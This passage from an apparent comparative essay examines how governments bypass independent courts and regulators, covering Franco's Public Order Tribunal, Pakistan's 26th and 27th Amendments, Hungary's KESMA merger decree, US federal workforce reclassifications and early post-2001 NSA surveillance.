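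Calling this retaliation would be rash, because the narrowing of the Court's financial guarantees began in September 2026, after rulings in the government's favour. The Court annulled part of a government decree on groundwater later, on 20 October, in a case about the failure to clean up a former gasworks in Budapest. On 11 November the bill still had to pass through committees and another full debate, and a vote was at least three weeks away.

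## Moving cases to another court in Franco's Spain and in Pakistan

Hungary's parliament left most objections to tax laws with no domestic court that could act on them. When a government instead moves cases to another court, people still get a hearing, but before different judges. Francisco Franco, Spain's dictator from 1939 to 1975, did this with political crimes. Pakistan's government has done it with constitutional cases, in two steps about a year apart.

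### Independent judges with little to decide

In *Judicial Independence in an Authoritarian Regime* (1975), the Spanish sociologist José Juan Toharia examined what judges thought under Franco and how much freedom they had. In 1972 he surveyed 194 judges, about a fifth of the total. He chose five of Spain's fifteen judicial territories to cover the country's main social and economic conditions, and picked judges at random within each. He left out the Supreme Court.

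Many of the judges in Franco's Spain did not share the dictatorship's ideology. Official propaganda portrayed society as a united whole in which conflict was artificial, but only 32 per cent of the judges thought that conflicts had solutions equally good for everyone, while 65 per cent thought that any settlement favoured one side. None of them wanted a criminal system so strict that it would sometimes convict the innocent. Of the 54 judges whom Toharia asked about the death penalty, 54 per cent thought it should not exist. He did not ask the others because senior figures in the judiciary resisted the survey, and he dropped some questions midway to keep it going.

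Answers to a questionnaire cannot show how a judge will rule when a minister cares about the result, so the rules of the judicial career are better evidence. Judges ran the entrance examination, and seniority decided who got vacant posts and the first promotion. With few exceptions, nobody could move a judge against his will, and only his colleagues could find him guilty of misconduct that justified removal. The government chose Supreme Court justices and the presidents of the main courts, usually from three names that senior judges put forward. An ambitious judge therefore had a reason to please the government, but most judges could spend a whole career without needing its favour.

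One judge told Toharia that Franco's dictatorship tolerated independent judges because they were powerless. The ordinary courts mostly decided disputes between private parties. Cases that might matter to the regime went to special tribunals, whose judges the government could appoint and remove at will.

The labour courts, one type of special tribunal, received 86,233 new cases in 1967, while the ordinary courts of first instance received 64,384. Labour court judges came from the ordinary judiciary but joined a separate service under the Ministry of Labour, which selected them and paid them more.

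Other tribunals did very little. The competition tribunal opened in March 1965 and had handled 98 cases by January 1973. It could not start an investigation itself, because that was the job of an agency under the Ministry of Commerce. The agency sent the tribunal only the cases the agency considered violations, and the government had to confirm any penalty. A keyholder who learns only of the computing projects a ministry chooses to report would be in much the same position.

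Toharia thought the arrangement helped the regime's reputation. People usually judge the rule of law by whether courts are independent, without asking how much the courts may decide, so the government could point to its ordinary judges as evidence. Lemke, who calls Toharia's study a landmark, concludes that anyone measuring judicial independence needs to examine a country's court system closely.

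### The Public Order Tribunal

From 1890, Spanish governments gave military courts more power over civilians, first for insults to military authorities and later for crimes involving explosives, printed attacks on the armed forces, and support for Basque or Catalan separatism. Within a month of replacing the monarchy in April 1931, the Second Republic confined military courts to military offences by soldiers. Franco reversed this. Toharia notes that a 1947 law sent terrorism cases to the military courts and defined terrorism loosely enough to include a bank robbery.

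On 2 December 1963 a law created the Public Order Tribunal, which sat in Madrid and had jurisdiction over the whole country. According to *Crónica legislativa sistematizada*, a digest of new legislation, the tribunal took over from military courts a group of offences, including political strikes, that a 1960 decree had treated as military rebellion. It also took over the offences handled by the Special Tribunal for Freemasonry and Communism, which dated from 1940 and was now closed. Because the new court's jurisdiction was exclusive, provincial courts could not try these cases either. Military courts kept jurisdiction over terrorism that caused serious damage and public alarm.

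*La oposición al franquismo en las sentencias del TOP* (Nuñez de Prado Clavell and Ramirez Ruiz, 2013) lists the other offences the tribunal tried, including crimes against the head of state, parliament and the cabinet, sedition, public disorder and illegal propaganda. The tribunal also tried threats, coercion, trespass and unlawful detention if the motive was political or social. A man who threatened his landlord over the rent would go before a provincial court, but if he made the same threat over politics, he would go before the tribunal in Madrid. Someone therefore had to decide what the motive was before any trial could begin.

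The official reasons were that one court would treat similar cases alike and that judges with no other work would finish them sooner. Trials followed a shortened procedure and could go ahead without the accused. The new procedural rules also applied to cases already begun but not yet judged.

The law formally placed the tribunal inside the ordinary judiciary, and its members had to be career judges, but the government chose which ones. Franco named the first prosecutor by decree, on the justice minister's proposal and after the cabinet discussed it (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 1964). A judge told Toharia that the ministry would never forget colleagues who asked to serve on the tribunal.

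Whether the tribunal bypassed independent judges depends on which court a defendant would otherwise have faced. Nuñez de Prado Clavell and Ramirez Ruiz, drawing on the historian Juan José del Águila, explain that Spain wanted an agreement with the European Economic Community. In June 1962 a congress in Munich that included Franco's opponents declared that Spain could not join without democratic institutions. The International Commission of Jurists (1962), a human rights organisation, criticised the state of the rule of law in Spain the same year. A civilian court that gave lighter sentences than the army would look more respectable. So a defendant who would have faced army officers probably gained, and one who would have faced a provincial court lost.

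*El Tribunal de Orden Público i la repressió política* (2013) argues that the tribunal reorganised repression without reducing it. Toharia's figures give this view some support. Military courts convicted 902 civilians in 1955 and 312 in 1963, then 372, 329 and 332 in the three years after the tribunal opened. Most of the fall therefore came before the tribunal had tried anyone, although convictions might have risen again without it.

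### Fraenkel's dual state

Ernst Fraenkel, a labour lawyer who practised in Berlin until he fled in 1938, had already described a more extreme division of this kind in *The Dual State* (1941). He argued that Nazi Germany had two systems of rule, which he called the normative state and the prerogative state. In the normative state, statutes, courts and contracts still worked, and a company could sue a supplier much as before. In the prerogative state, the police and the party acted without legal limits.

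No fixed boundary separated the two. The political authorities could declare any matter political, and the law then stopped protecting the people involved. Ordinary judges kept only the cases the authorities had not yet claimed. A Prussian law of February 1936, for example, barred the administrative courts from reviewing the orders of the Gestapo, the secret police.

The Nazi regime moved treason cases to another court after an unwelcome verdict. When a fire destroyed much of the Reichstag, the parliament building, in February 1933, the regime blamed a communist conspiracy and put five men on trial before the Reichsgericht, Germany's highest ordinary court. In December the judges sentenced Marinus van der Lubbe to death and acquitted the other four for lack of evidence. A law of 24 April 1934 moved treason cases to a new People's Court. Hitler appointed its members, and only two of the five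 judges on each panel needed legal training. The rest came mainly from the party, the police and the armed forces, and defendants could not appeal. The Reichsgericht continued to hear appeals in other cases.

Toharia tentatively suggested that authoritarian regimes leave judges independent but take cases away from them, while totalitarian regimes keep a single court system and control its judges. Nazi Germany does not fit this distinction, since it both took cases away from the ordinary courts and controlled their judges. In Franco's Spain, published statutes set out, however vaguely, which crimes went to the special courts, whereas in Germany, as Fraenkel described it, the authorities could change the dividing line for a single case.

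### Pakistan's constitutional benches

Until 2024 any judge of Pakistan's Supreme Court could sit on constitutional cases, and the Court's senior judges decided which judges heard each case. In July 2024 the Court ruled by 8 votes to 5 that the party of Imran Khan, the imprisoned former prime minister, was entitled to a share of the parliamentary seats reserved for women and minorities. The decision threatened to keep Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif's coalition below the two-thirds majority it needed to amend the constitution without votes from other parties.

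Three months later, on the night of 20 to 21 October 2024, parliament passed the 26th Amendment with help from outside the coalition. Constitutional cases stayed in the Supreme Court, but only judges on new constitutional benches could hear them. The Judicial Commission, which already appointed senior judges, would select those judges. The amendment also gave judges only five of the Commission's thirteen seats and gave the rest to members of parliament, government law officers and others.

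On 5 November the Commission voted 7 to 5 for a bench of seven judges under Aminuddin Khan. The bench excluded the two most senior judges after the chief justice, both from the July majority. This resembles the control of panels that Kosař and Šipulová describe. The judges left off the bench kept their posts and full salaries but could no longer hear constitutional cases.

The selected judges soon reversed two major rulings. In May 2025 they allowed military courts to try civilians accused of attacking army property, which the Supreme Court had forbidden in 2023. In June they overturned the July 2024 ruling on reserved seats, which had kept the governing coalition from holding two-thirds of the National Assembly, the lower house. Most of the seats then went to the coalition, giving it that majority. It still needed votes from outside the coalition in the Senate to amend the constitution again.

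### The Federal Constitutional Court

The 27th Amendment went to the Senate on 8 November 2025 and became law on the 13th. Published in The Gazette of Pakistan as the *Constitution (Twenty-seventh Amendment) Act, 2025* (2025), it took effect at once. JURIST's *Pakistan dispatch* (2025), an article for a legal news service, calls the speed striking and says there was no public engagement.

The amendment created a separate Federal Constitutional Court and gave it four main groups of cases:

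- disputes between the federal and provincial governments, or between provinces
- petitions to enforce fundamental rights in matters of public interest
- appeals from high court rulings on petitions against public authorities, except in rent and family matters
- appeals from the high courts on substantial questions about the constitution

Every pending case within the new court's jurisdiction also passed to it from the other courts, according to the International Commission of Jurists' *Pakistan*. According to a summary in The Express Tribune, the amendment abolished the Supreme Court's power to open a case on its own initiative. It also repealed the constitutional benches, barely a year after parliament had created them.

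The new court can call for the record of any case that may involve a substantial constitutional question, and then make orders in it. This gives it considerable control over its own jurisdiction, which is notable because the government chose the court's members.

But the government chose the first members. On the prime minister's advice, the president appointed Aminuddin Khan, who had led the constitutional benches, as the first chief justice. After consulting Khan, the president appointed six more judges, also on the prime minister's advice. The Judicial Commission fills later vacancies. Dawn's *President Zardari gives assent to 27th Constitutional Amendment* (2025) reported that Khan was likely to take the oath the day after the amendment became law, and he did. He was about to reach the Supreme Court's retirement age of 65, but judges of the new court serve until 68.

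Two Supreme Court judges, Mansoor Ali Shah and Athar Minallah, resigned on the day the amendment became law. Both had joined the July 2024 majority, and both said the amendment had destroyed the constitution they had sworn to defend. Shams Mahmood Mirza of the Lahore High Court resigned two days later. The resignations were understandable as protests, but they removed three critics from the courts and gave the reshaped Judicial Commission more vacancies to fill. Hasan Azhar Rizvi, one of the new court's first members, had also joined the July 2024 majority, so not all the judges who moved there had sided with the government.

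### The new court's decisions

A dispute over Pakistan's super tax, an additional charge on large profits, passed through every stage of the reorganisation. The tax was introduced in 2015 to help people displaced by terrorism. Companies challenged it, and some high courts ruled that it was discriminatory. According to Geo News' *Federal Constitutional Court upholds super tax*, the dispute moved from the Supreme Court to a constitutional bench after the 26th Amendment, and then to the Federal Constitutional Court after the 27th. In January 2026 three judges led by Chief Justice Khan upheld the tax and found that the high courts had been wrong. A lawyer for the revenue authorities estimated that the decision was worth about 310 billion rupees (just over US$1 billion) to the federal government.

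Companies had reason to distrust the process, because the government was a party to the case, its amendments twice changed who would decide it, and it named the judges who finally did. The outcome does not prove that the new court was biased, though. Courts in many countries give parliaments wide freedom over tax, and the judges did exempt mutual funds and some other bodies.

The court has also ruled against the state's interests. UA.News' *Pakistan court dismisses petitions to review Income Support Levy Act ruling* reports that the court refused to reopen a 2021 Supreme Court judgment against another federal levy. Parliament had passed that levy as a money bill, a shorter procedure that doesn't need both houses' approval, and the judges agreed that Parliament should have used the ordinary procedure. Chief Justice Khan had sat on the bench that gave the 2021 judgment, so he was defending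 his own earlier decision.

UA.News' *Pakistan court orders enforcement of ruling in case of dismissed employees* reports another case, in which the court told public employers to obey a 2021 Supreme Court order reinstating thousands of dismissed staff. The court criticised the employers for delay but decided against stronger measures for now.

A third group of rulings concerns the power of judges. *FCC overturns Supreme Court's Nasla Tower demolition orders* (Ijaz, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the court withdrew Supreme Court orders of 2018 and 2019 against illegal buildings in Karachi. The court held that the provincial government was responsible for acting against such buildings, and that judges should keep to the disputes in front of them. The local administration had already demolished Nasla Tower in 2021. The ruling gave officials more freedom from the courts, but required them to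 follow fair procedures before demolishing anything.

These decisions do not show that the government always wins. They are also only the cases that newspapers chose to report, so they can't give a reliable success rate. The hardest test would be a challenge to the 27th Amendment itself. The court that the amendment created would make the final ruling, and its judges would have to consider whether they should hold their posts. The same transfer covered challenges to the 26th Amendment, which were still pending in November 2025.

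### The government's defence

The official reason for the new court is specialised adjudication, according to The News' *27th Amendment from CPE lens*. *Constitution (Twenty-Seventh Amendment)*, a summary by the law firm Khalid Zafar & Associates, adds that the Supreme Court would be able to concentrate on its appeals. Supporters also point out that Germany, Italy and many other democracies have separate constitutional courts.

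This argument has some merit. The Supreme Court had more than 50,000 cases waiting, and constitutional disputes can take a lot of time. The super tax dispute alone took seventeen hearings in the new court. The parties of Benazir Bhutto and Nawaz Sharif, which now govern together, had also proposed a federal constitutional court in a joint charter in 2006, long before the dispute over reserved seats.

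Politicians also had grounds to complain about the old system. In 2017 the Supreme Court disqualified Nawaz Sharif, the present prime minister's brother, from office, using its power to enforce fundamental rights directly. Many lawyers who disliked the 27th Amendment had also criticised the Court for starting cases on its own initiative and running public policy through its rulings.

The new court has held that high courts must give judgment within 90 days of reserving a decision, and that a later judgment may be void for that reason alone (Geo News, *Federal Constitutional Court rules delayed verdicts beyond stipulated time 'unlawful'*). The case concerned a pension, and the Sindh High Court had taken about ten months to decide it.

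None of this explains why the prime minister had to choose the first judges, or why the new court needed the pending cases. In Germany, each house of parliament elects half of the Federal Constitutional Court's judges by a two-thirds majority, so a government normally has to agree on names with part of the opposition. A similar requirement applied to the first judges in 1951. The German court was created as part of a new constitutional order and did not take pending cases from a supreme court that had been ruling against the government. In Pakistan, the government chose the first judges, and the old court's cases moved to the new court within days. The choice of judges and the transfer of cases both make the 27th Amendment look like a bypass, even though a permanent constitutional court is a respectable institution.

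But copying Germany's voting rule might not have been enough in Pakistan in November 2025. The coalition held two-thirds of the National Assembly, and in the Senate it had just reached the 64 votes it needed for the amendment, with two opposition senators voting in favor. If those two had voted with it again, it could have elected the judges too. Hungary's two-thirds rule gave even less protection once Fidesz held that many seats. It would have been safer to reserve some nominations for the opposition, or to delay the new court's opening until after the next election, because the government could not have been sure who would choose the judges then.

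Transferring pending cases is easier to defend than the choice of judges, because two courts with power over the same constitutional questions could contradict each other for years. But parliament could have let the Supreme Court finish the cases it had already begun to hear and sent only new ones to the new court. That would have prevented the government from changing the judges in its own pending cases, though it would have slightly delayed the benefits of specialisation. Hungary's government could change the judges in its cases when the official in charge of the country's courts moved cases between them.

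### Secrecy, speed and what the old courts kept

Newspapers covered the Spanish tribunal's trials widely, but the state kept the tribunal's statistics secret. Toharia therefore had to estimate its workload from press reports of trial number 1,001 in December 1973, which suggested about 100 cases a year. Nuñez de Prado Clavell and Ramirez Ruiz later read 348 judgments in the tribunal's own books. They describe these as a tenth of the total, which implies roughly 270 judgments a year, more than twice Toharia's estimate.

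Pakistan's government concealed much less. It published the amendment in the gazette, journalists reported the first appointments, and the new court's judgments are public. But opponents had too little time to organise against the change. The new court's chief justice took his oath six days after the bill reached the Senate. In Spain, military courts had acquired their power over civilians gradually over half a century, and the law of 1963 took effect sixty days after publication.

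Spain's ordinary courts continued to hear private disputes and most ordinary criminal cases. The Supreme Court also kept some control over the Public Order Tribunal. When Basque defendants refused to answer in Castilian Spanish, the tribunal convicted them of contempt, and the Supreme Court overturned some of those convictions. In June 1970 the country's bar associations unanimously called for the tribunal's abolition, and many lawyers refused to appear before it. The tribunal then prosecuted several of them for contempt and began sentencing defendants whose lawyers stayed silent.

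Pakistan's Supreme Court kept ordinary civil and criminal appeals, along with rent and family matters, but it cannot review decisions of the new Federal Constitutional Court. The two courts disagree about their relationship. Dawn's *FCC affirms all other courts, including SC, are ‘constitutionally mandated’ to adhere* reports a December 2025 order in which the Federal Constitutional Court declared that its judgments bind every court in the country, including the Supreme Court. In a 2026 ruling described in Geo News' *SC, FCC have distinct jurisdictions, neither is subordinate, rules Supreme Court*, the Supreme Court accepted that it must follow the new court on questions of law, but insisted that the two are equals and that neither may hear appeals from the other.

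Pakistan's change went further than Franco's in this respect, because it removed work that the country's highest judges had done for decades. Spain's ordinary judges had little constitutional power to begin with.

Pakistan's arrangement is also harder to undo than Spain's was. In January 1977, a little over a year after Franco's death, the Spanish government abolished the Public Order Tribunal by decree-law (*Real Decreto-ley 2/1977*). Diario 16's *Adiós al Tribunal Político (TOP)* ("farewell to the political court") reported that the cabinet had decided at the same meeting to move terrorism cases from military courts to ordinary ones. A future Pakistani government would need a two-thirds majority in both houses of parliament to return constitutional cases to the Supreme Court.

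## Exemption and reclassification by the executive in Hungary and the United States

Franco's government and Pakistan's needed new legislation to send cases to different judges. A government can avoid legislating by relabelling a company, an agency or a job, if an existing law lets it decide which category each belongs to. Hungary's government used relabelling in 2018 to exempt a huge media merger from competition review. The United States government used it in 2025 and 2026 to remove federal employees from the jurisdiction of two boards that Congress had set up to hear their disputes.

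### The KESMA merger

In Hungary, companies above a certain revenue need approval from the competition authority, the GVH, before they merge. Infostart's *Reagált a Gazdasági Versenyhivatal, hogy a kormány le akarja váltani a vezetőjét* (2026) describes the GVH as an autonomous body independent of the government, and the GVH's press office says that its president reports only to parliament. When media companies merge, the GVH must also consult the Media Council, a regulator that considers whether the public would still have enough independent sources of opinion.

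On 28 November 2018, businessmen friendly to Fidesz donated 476 media outlets to the Central European Press and Media Foundation (KESMA), which was only a few months old, according to Medvegy's *Orbán's Media Empire Unlawfully Given Green Light*, an article for the campaign group Liberties. Index's *Hungarian Constitutional Court approves exempting pro-government media from antitrust regulation* (2020) puts the number at nearly 500. The outlets included every regional newspaper, the only national commercial radio station and a 24-hour news channel. Medvegy estimates that KESMA ended up with 40 per cent of the turnover in news and public affairs.

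The foundation notified the GVH of the merger the same day. A week later, on 5 December, Prime Minister Viktor Orbán signed a decree that relied on Section 24/A of the Competition Act, which the Fidesz majority had added in 2013. The section lets the government declare, in the public interest, that a merger is of national strategic importance. Such a merger does not need the GVH's approval. The section lists job security and stable supply as examples of a public interest, but the government can cite others.

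The decree was essentially one sentence. It named the four companies that held the outlets and declared their acquisition by KESMA strategically important "in the public interest", without explaining what that interest was. Official statements at the time referred to rescuing the printed press and keeping local news alive, especially in the counties. Opposition members of parliament replied that some of the companies printed nothing and that their revenues had grown considerably.

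The decree also removed the Media Council from the process without mentioning it. The Council gives its opinion only as part of a GVH review, so without a review, nobody had to ask for it.

### What the Hungarian courts decided

Szabad Pécs, a local news site that competed with KESMA, asked the Budapest High Court to make the GVH examine the merger. The GVH had closed the case by issuing a certificate, which the companies needed to register the new ownership. In its own account, the GVH (2020) dates this certificate to 28 November, a week before the decree it gives as the reason, so the date is probably a mistake.

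In December 2019 the High Court ruled that the GVH should not have issued a certificate and told it to decide again. Medvegy, whose organisation includes the civil liberties group that represented the news site, reported that the GVH had acted unlawfully and now had to repeat the procedure. The GVH, however, reported that the court had confirmed it had no power over the merger, because a decree under Section 24/A applies even to a merger the companies have already notified.

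Both accounts can be largely right. The GVH had to issue a formal, properly reasoned decision, but the decree allowed only one outcome, and the GVH rejected the notification for lack of jurisdiction. By then KESMA had already merged eleven of its companies into one, Mediaworks, in September 2019.

Fifty-one members of parliament separately asked the Constitutional Court (Alkotmánybíróság) to annul the decree. The limit on reviewing tax laws did not apply, but the judges rejected the petition on 23 June 2020, with two dissents.

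The judges accepted that they could review a decree even if it concerned a single transaction. They then asked what public interest the decree served. Justice Minister Judit Varga had told them that this was for the government to decide, and that the government could not share its responsibility for economic policy with constitutional bodies. The judges agreed that national strategy is a political choice, for which a government answers mainly to voters. They said they had neither the power nor the means to weigh a merger's advantages, and would overrule the government's view of the public interest only in extreme cases.

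The decree still had to name some public interest, and the judges inferred one from its wording. The Hungarian sentence used the word for "merger" twice where once would have been enough. Courts must presume that laws have a sensible purpose, so the judges concluded that the repetition meant the merger was itself the public interest. In support, they cited two other decrees under the same section. One, from March 2020, justified an electricity company's purchase by the security of energy supply. Another, from 2014, justified a merger of savings institutions by jobs and rural banking, among other things. But those decrees seem to count against the Court's reading, because they show that the government could state a reason when it wanted to.

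After this ruling, it is hard to see how a decree could fail the public interest test. If a government labels a merger strategic because it is in the public interest, and then defines that interest as the merger itself, a court has nothing to check. Osservatorio sulle fonti, an Italian journal on sources of law, describes the position more neutrally, saying that the executive decides whether to apply the label and courts can review that decision only to a limited extent.

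The Court did say that the government could not escape its constitutional duties simply by calling something strategic, and that judges would weigh the stated interest against the right or value at stake in each case. Here they found that the interest in the merger outweighed the indirect risk to press diversity, since other media rules still applied. They added that, if asked, they could examine whether a strategic merger damaged press diversity. But they held that this petition had not raised the actual state of the media market, so they considered only whether the decree could lawfully remove the need for the Media Council's opinion. The GVH had no jurisdiction and the Media Council gave no opinion, so none of the three bodies assessed how the merger affected competition or the press.

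In a dissent joined by Péter Szalay, Judge Balázs Schanda accepted that a government may sacrifice competition to other aims, but argued that it may not sacrifice press diversity, which the constitution expressly protects. He also noticed the perverse result that mergers important enough to earn the label avoid the diversity check that less important ones go through. He did not think the Constitutional Court could do this check instead, because judges lack the expertise to say whether a media market is diverse. His view seems the stronger one, because the majority had just said that it could not judge the merits of a merger.

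### Whether a review would have changed anything

The two regulators that lost jurisdiction over the case did not defend their role. When the Constitutional Court asked for their views, the GVH said that Section 24/A raised no constitutional problem and that the government had discretion to decide what was in the public interest. The Media Council said that other rules protected diversity well enough. Both may have given their honest reading of the law. But competition law professor Cseres (2026) argues in *A rendszerváltásnak a Gazdasági Versenyhivatalig is el kell érnie* that under Orbán the GVH stayed formally independent while competition mattered less and less in its work.

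If so, the GVH might well have approved the merger anyway. But a review takes time and ends in a reasoned decision that a competitor can challenge in court. The decree avoided the delay and the written assessment, and it meant the government did not have to depend on officials who might have attached conditions. Cseres notes that the label also covered the purchase of Vodafone's Hungarian business by the technology company 4iG.

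Hungary's new government wants to change the authority's leadership. Czinkóczi (2026), in *Leváltaná a Tisza a Gazdasági Versenyhivatal elnökét*, reported on 3 December 2026 that a bill from Tisza members would restructure the GVH and, on 1 January 2027, end the terms of its president, Csaba Balázs Rigó, and of the deputy who chairs its decision-making council. Cseres thinks removing the deputy may conflict with EU law, and argues that new leaders will not be enough unless political influence over the authority also shrinks. The events of 2018 support her argument, because even an independent president would have had no power to examine KESMA once the decree was in force.

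### Two boards for American federal employees

Congress created the Merit Systems Protection Board and the Federal Labor Relations Authority in 1978. The Merit Systems Protection Board hears appeals from federal employees against dismissal, demotion and long suspensions, and it can order an agency to reinstate them. The Federal Labor Relations Authority handles disputes between agencies and unions, such as a complaint that an agency refused to negotiate. Each has three members, appointed by the president with the Senate's consent. Under the 1978 law, the president may remove them only for specific failings. In February 2025, while the reclassification was also under way, President Donald Trump dismissed a member of each body without claiming such a failing.

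#### Executive Order 14251

The federal labour statute gives most civilian employees the right to bargain through a union. It also lets the president exclude an agency, or part of one, if he determines that it has intelligence, counterintelligence, investigative or national security work as "a primary function" and that applying the statute there is incompatible with national security. Earlier presidents mostly used this clause for intelligence and law enforcement units.

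On 27 March 2025 Trump used this power in Executive Order 14251 to exclude the Departments of State, Justice and Veterans Affairs, nearly all of the Treasury, the Environmental Protection Agency and many other bodies. Unions estimated that the order covered about two-thirds of the federal workforce, or roughly a million people. A second order in August added NASA and the National Weather Service, among others. Once an agency is excluded, none of the labour statute applies to it, so the Federal Labor Relations Authority loses jurisdiction over it.

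The government officially said that bargaining hampered agencies with vital security missions. In a fact sheet issued with the order, the White House also complained that "certain Federal unions have declared war on President Trump's agenda" and cited the number of grievances that unions had filed at Veterans Affairs. The security rationale is hard to reconcile with the order itself, which let police officers and firefighters keep their bargaining rights but removed those of hospital cleaners and tax clerks, whose work is less related to security.

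The National Treasury Employees Union sued in Washington. The government argued, among other things, that the union should have gone first to the Federal Labor Relations Authority, although the order had just removed these agencies from that body's jurisdiction. Judge Paul Friedman rejected this argument and blocked the order in April 2025 for the agencies where the union represents staff. Courts normally presume that a president has made the findings a statute requires. Friedman thought the fact sheet and the breadth of the exclusions together overcame that presumption.

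An appeals court suspended his injunction in May, by two votes to one. It found that the union had not shown irreparable harm, partly because the administration had told agencies not to end union contracts until the litigation was over. The court did not decide whether the order was lawful. In June, Judge James Donato in San Francisco blocked the order in a case that other unions brought, holding that it probably punished them for their speech. A different appeals court suspended that injunction on 1 August, because it thought the president would probably have issued the order regardless of the unions' speech. Within days the Department of Veterans Affairs ended most of its union contracts.

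Congress could repeal the exclusions. In December 2025 the House of Representatives voted 231 to 195 to do so, with twenty Republicans in favour, and the bill went to the Senate. Even if the Senate passed it, the president could veto it, so restoring the jurisdiction he took from the Authority with his signature alone would probably take two-thirds of both chambers.

#### Schedule Policy/Career

Employees have no right to appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board if the president has excepted their posts from the ordinary competitive service and determined that the posts are of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character". For decades, administrations applied these words mainly to political appointees, who arrive and leave with the president.

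In October 2020 Trump created a category called Schedule F, which would have applied the same words to career staff. President Biden abolished it three months later, before agencies had moved significant numbers of people, and in 2024 his administration issued a regulation to make it harder to revive. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revived the category by Executive Order 14171 and renamed it Schedule Policy/Career. The Office of Personnel Management, whose director the president can remove at will, published the final regulation in February 2026. It estimated that about 50,000 posts, around 2 per cent of the workforce, would move.

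The government argued that dismissing a poor performer takes too long, and that some career officials had obstructed policies that voters had chosen. Under the 2025 order, these employees must carry out the president's policies faithfully and can be dismissed if they don't, though they need not support him personally. The argument for this is serious, because an elected government that cannot rely on its own officials cannot keep its promises. But the officials who most need an independent appeal are those whose professional advice a minister or agency head dislikes, and their work is also the easiest to classify as "policy".

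Unions began challenging the plan in court in January 2025. They argue that Congress meant the exception for political appointees, and that career employees cannot lose protections they have earned because the executive reclassifies their posts. The final regulation did not move anyone into the new schedule. That requires a further order from the president listing the posts, and until he issues it, a court may decide that a challenge is premature. As of early 2026, no court had issued a final ruling on the new schedule.

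#### Layoff and probation appeals

Congress established some rights of appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board by statute, including the ordinary appeal against dismissal for misconduct. Others exist only because the Office of Personnel Management granted them by regulation, and it can withdraw those without going to Congress.

At the end of December 2025 the office proposed to take over appeals from probationary employees, who are usually in their first year or two and could already appeal only on narrow grounds, such as political bias. In February 2026, while that proposal was pending, it proposed to do the same with appeals against layoffs, which it would normally decide from written submissions without a hearing. The layoff proposal could in principle affect almost any civil servant, but only when an agency abolishes jobs.

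The office gave speed and lower cost as its reasons. These are reasonable aims, especially since the Board received thousands of extra appeals in 2025 and for months had too few members to decide cases at the top level. But the personnel office is hardly neutral. In February 2025 it joined in instructing agencies to plan large layoffs, and a federal judge later found that it had unlawfully directed mass dismissals of probationary staff. An employee would therefore bring her appeal to an office that answers to the president and may have prompted the decision she is appealing.

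#### One employee before and after

A hypothetical analyst at the Environmental Protection Agency has drafted pollution rules for twelve years and belongs to a union. In 2024 her managers want to dismiss her for misconduct.

A US federal agency that wants to dismiss a career civil servant must give her thirty days' notice in most cases, state its reasons and let her reply. If it dismisses her, she can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, where a judge hears witnesses and the agency has to prove its case. She can then appeal to a federal appeals court. Her union can instead take the dismissal to an outside arbitrator under its contract with the agency.

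Under Executive Order 14251, a federal employee can no longer challenge a decision through her union once her agency stops honouring the union contract. She can still appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, because that right comes from a different part of the law.

Suppose the president then places her post in Schedule Policy/Career. Her duties and salary stay the same, but the agency can dismiss her without the old procedure, and she can no longer appeal to the Board. She can still bring a discrimination claim. The new regulation forbids agencies to dismiss her for her political allegiance, but leaves her agency to enforce the ban. If the agency instead abolishes her post to save money, the personnel office would hear her appeal under the 2026 proposal.

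The two labels have more effect together than either has alone. The Board still protected her after the union lost its contract, and if the union had kept that contract, it might have protected her after she lost access to the Board.

### Whether anyone can check the label

In all these cases, the executive decided whether the independent body had jurisdiction. The cases differ in what the executive had to show and in what a judge could do about the decision.

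| Change | Who decides | Reasons required | Review by a court |
|---|---|---|---|
| KESMA exemption | Hungary's government, by decree | A public interest, which the government itself defines | The Constitutional Court heard the case but deferred to the government |
| Executive Order 14251 | The president | Two findings, which he need not explain | Two judges blocked the order, and appeals courts let it operate during the litigation |
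| Schedule Policy/Career | The president, after advice from agencies and the personnel office | A finding about the post's character | Undecided in early 2026 |
| Layoff appeals (proposed) | The personnel office, by regulation | Published reasons and answers to public comments | Ordinary review of regulations |

A duty to give reasons helps only if someone can test them. American law does not require the president to publish his reasons for a national security exclusion. In 1989 a federal appeals court presumed that President Reagan had made the required findings and upheld an earlier exclusion that did not state them. The personnel office had to publish its plan for Schedule Policy/Career and respond to about 40,000 comments, most of them hostile. Yet the regulation lets only the president choose the posts, and the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the statute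 under which courts normally review agency decisions does not cover him. The published reasons therefore explain why the category exists, but the president may give none for moving a particular analyst's post into it and so removing her right of appeal.

The wording of the power matters more. "Public interest" is so broad that the Hungarian judges could accept almost any answer, including a circular one. Whether national security work is "a primary function" of an agency is a narrower and partly factual test, so a judge can examine the agency's daily work, as Friedman did. The phrase about policy-making posts falls between the two, because nearly every senior official influences policy to some degree. The choice between broad and narrow wording would also matter for keyholders if a government could exempt a computing project by calling it defence work.

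A precise test is of little use, though, if the label takes effect while the courts are still considering it. By the time Szabad Pécs won its case in December 2019, KESMA had reorganised its companies. The American unions won two injunctions but lost both within weeks, and Veterans Affairs cancelled its contracts before any court had finally decided whether the order was lawful. A later judgment can restore a contract, but it cannot easily make up for the months in which employees had no union to represent them, or separate newspapers that have shared an owner for years. Keeping the old rules in force until a court had checked the label, except in genuine emergencies, would have made a real difference. The KESMA decree could then have waited for the Constitutional Court, since the government had not claimed that the merger was urgent.

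## American surveillance outside the court set up to approve it, 2001 to 2008

The orders that took KESMA out of competition review and American employees out of their unions were public, so opponents could challenge them in court. In October 2001, President George W. Bush secretly ordered the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, to conduct surveillance inside the United States that the law allowed only with a judge's approval. No statute changed, and the judges kept their posts and their jurisdiction.

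### The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court

For decades American presidents ordered wiretaps for national security on their own authority. A Senate committee led by Frank Church reported in 1976 that the FBI had used such wiretaps against Martin Luther King, among others, and that three telegraph companies had given the NSA copies of international telegrams for thirty years. Congress responded in 1978 with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which created a special court to approve national security surveillance inside the country.

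The Chief Justice chooses the court's members from among federal judges, who hold office for life, for terms of up to seven years on the court. They sit in secret and usually hear only from the government. Under the 1978 Act, the government had to show probable cause to believe that its target was a foreign power or a foreign power's agent, who could be a member of a foreign terrorist group. The Attorney General, who heads the Justice Department, had to approve each application first.

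Whether the NSA needed a court order depended partly on where it intercepted a message. If it used a cable inside the United States, it generally needed an order to collect a call between Kabul and Chicago, but not one between Kabul and Karachi.

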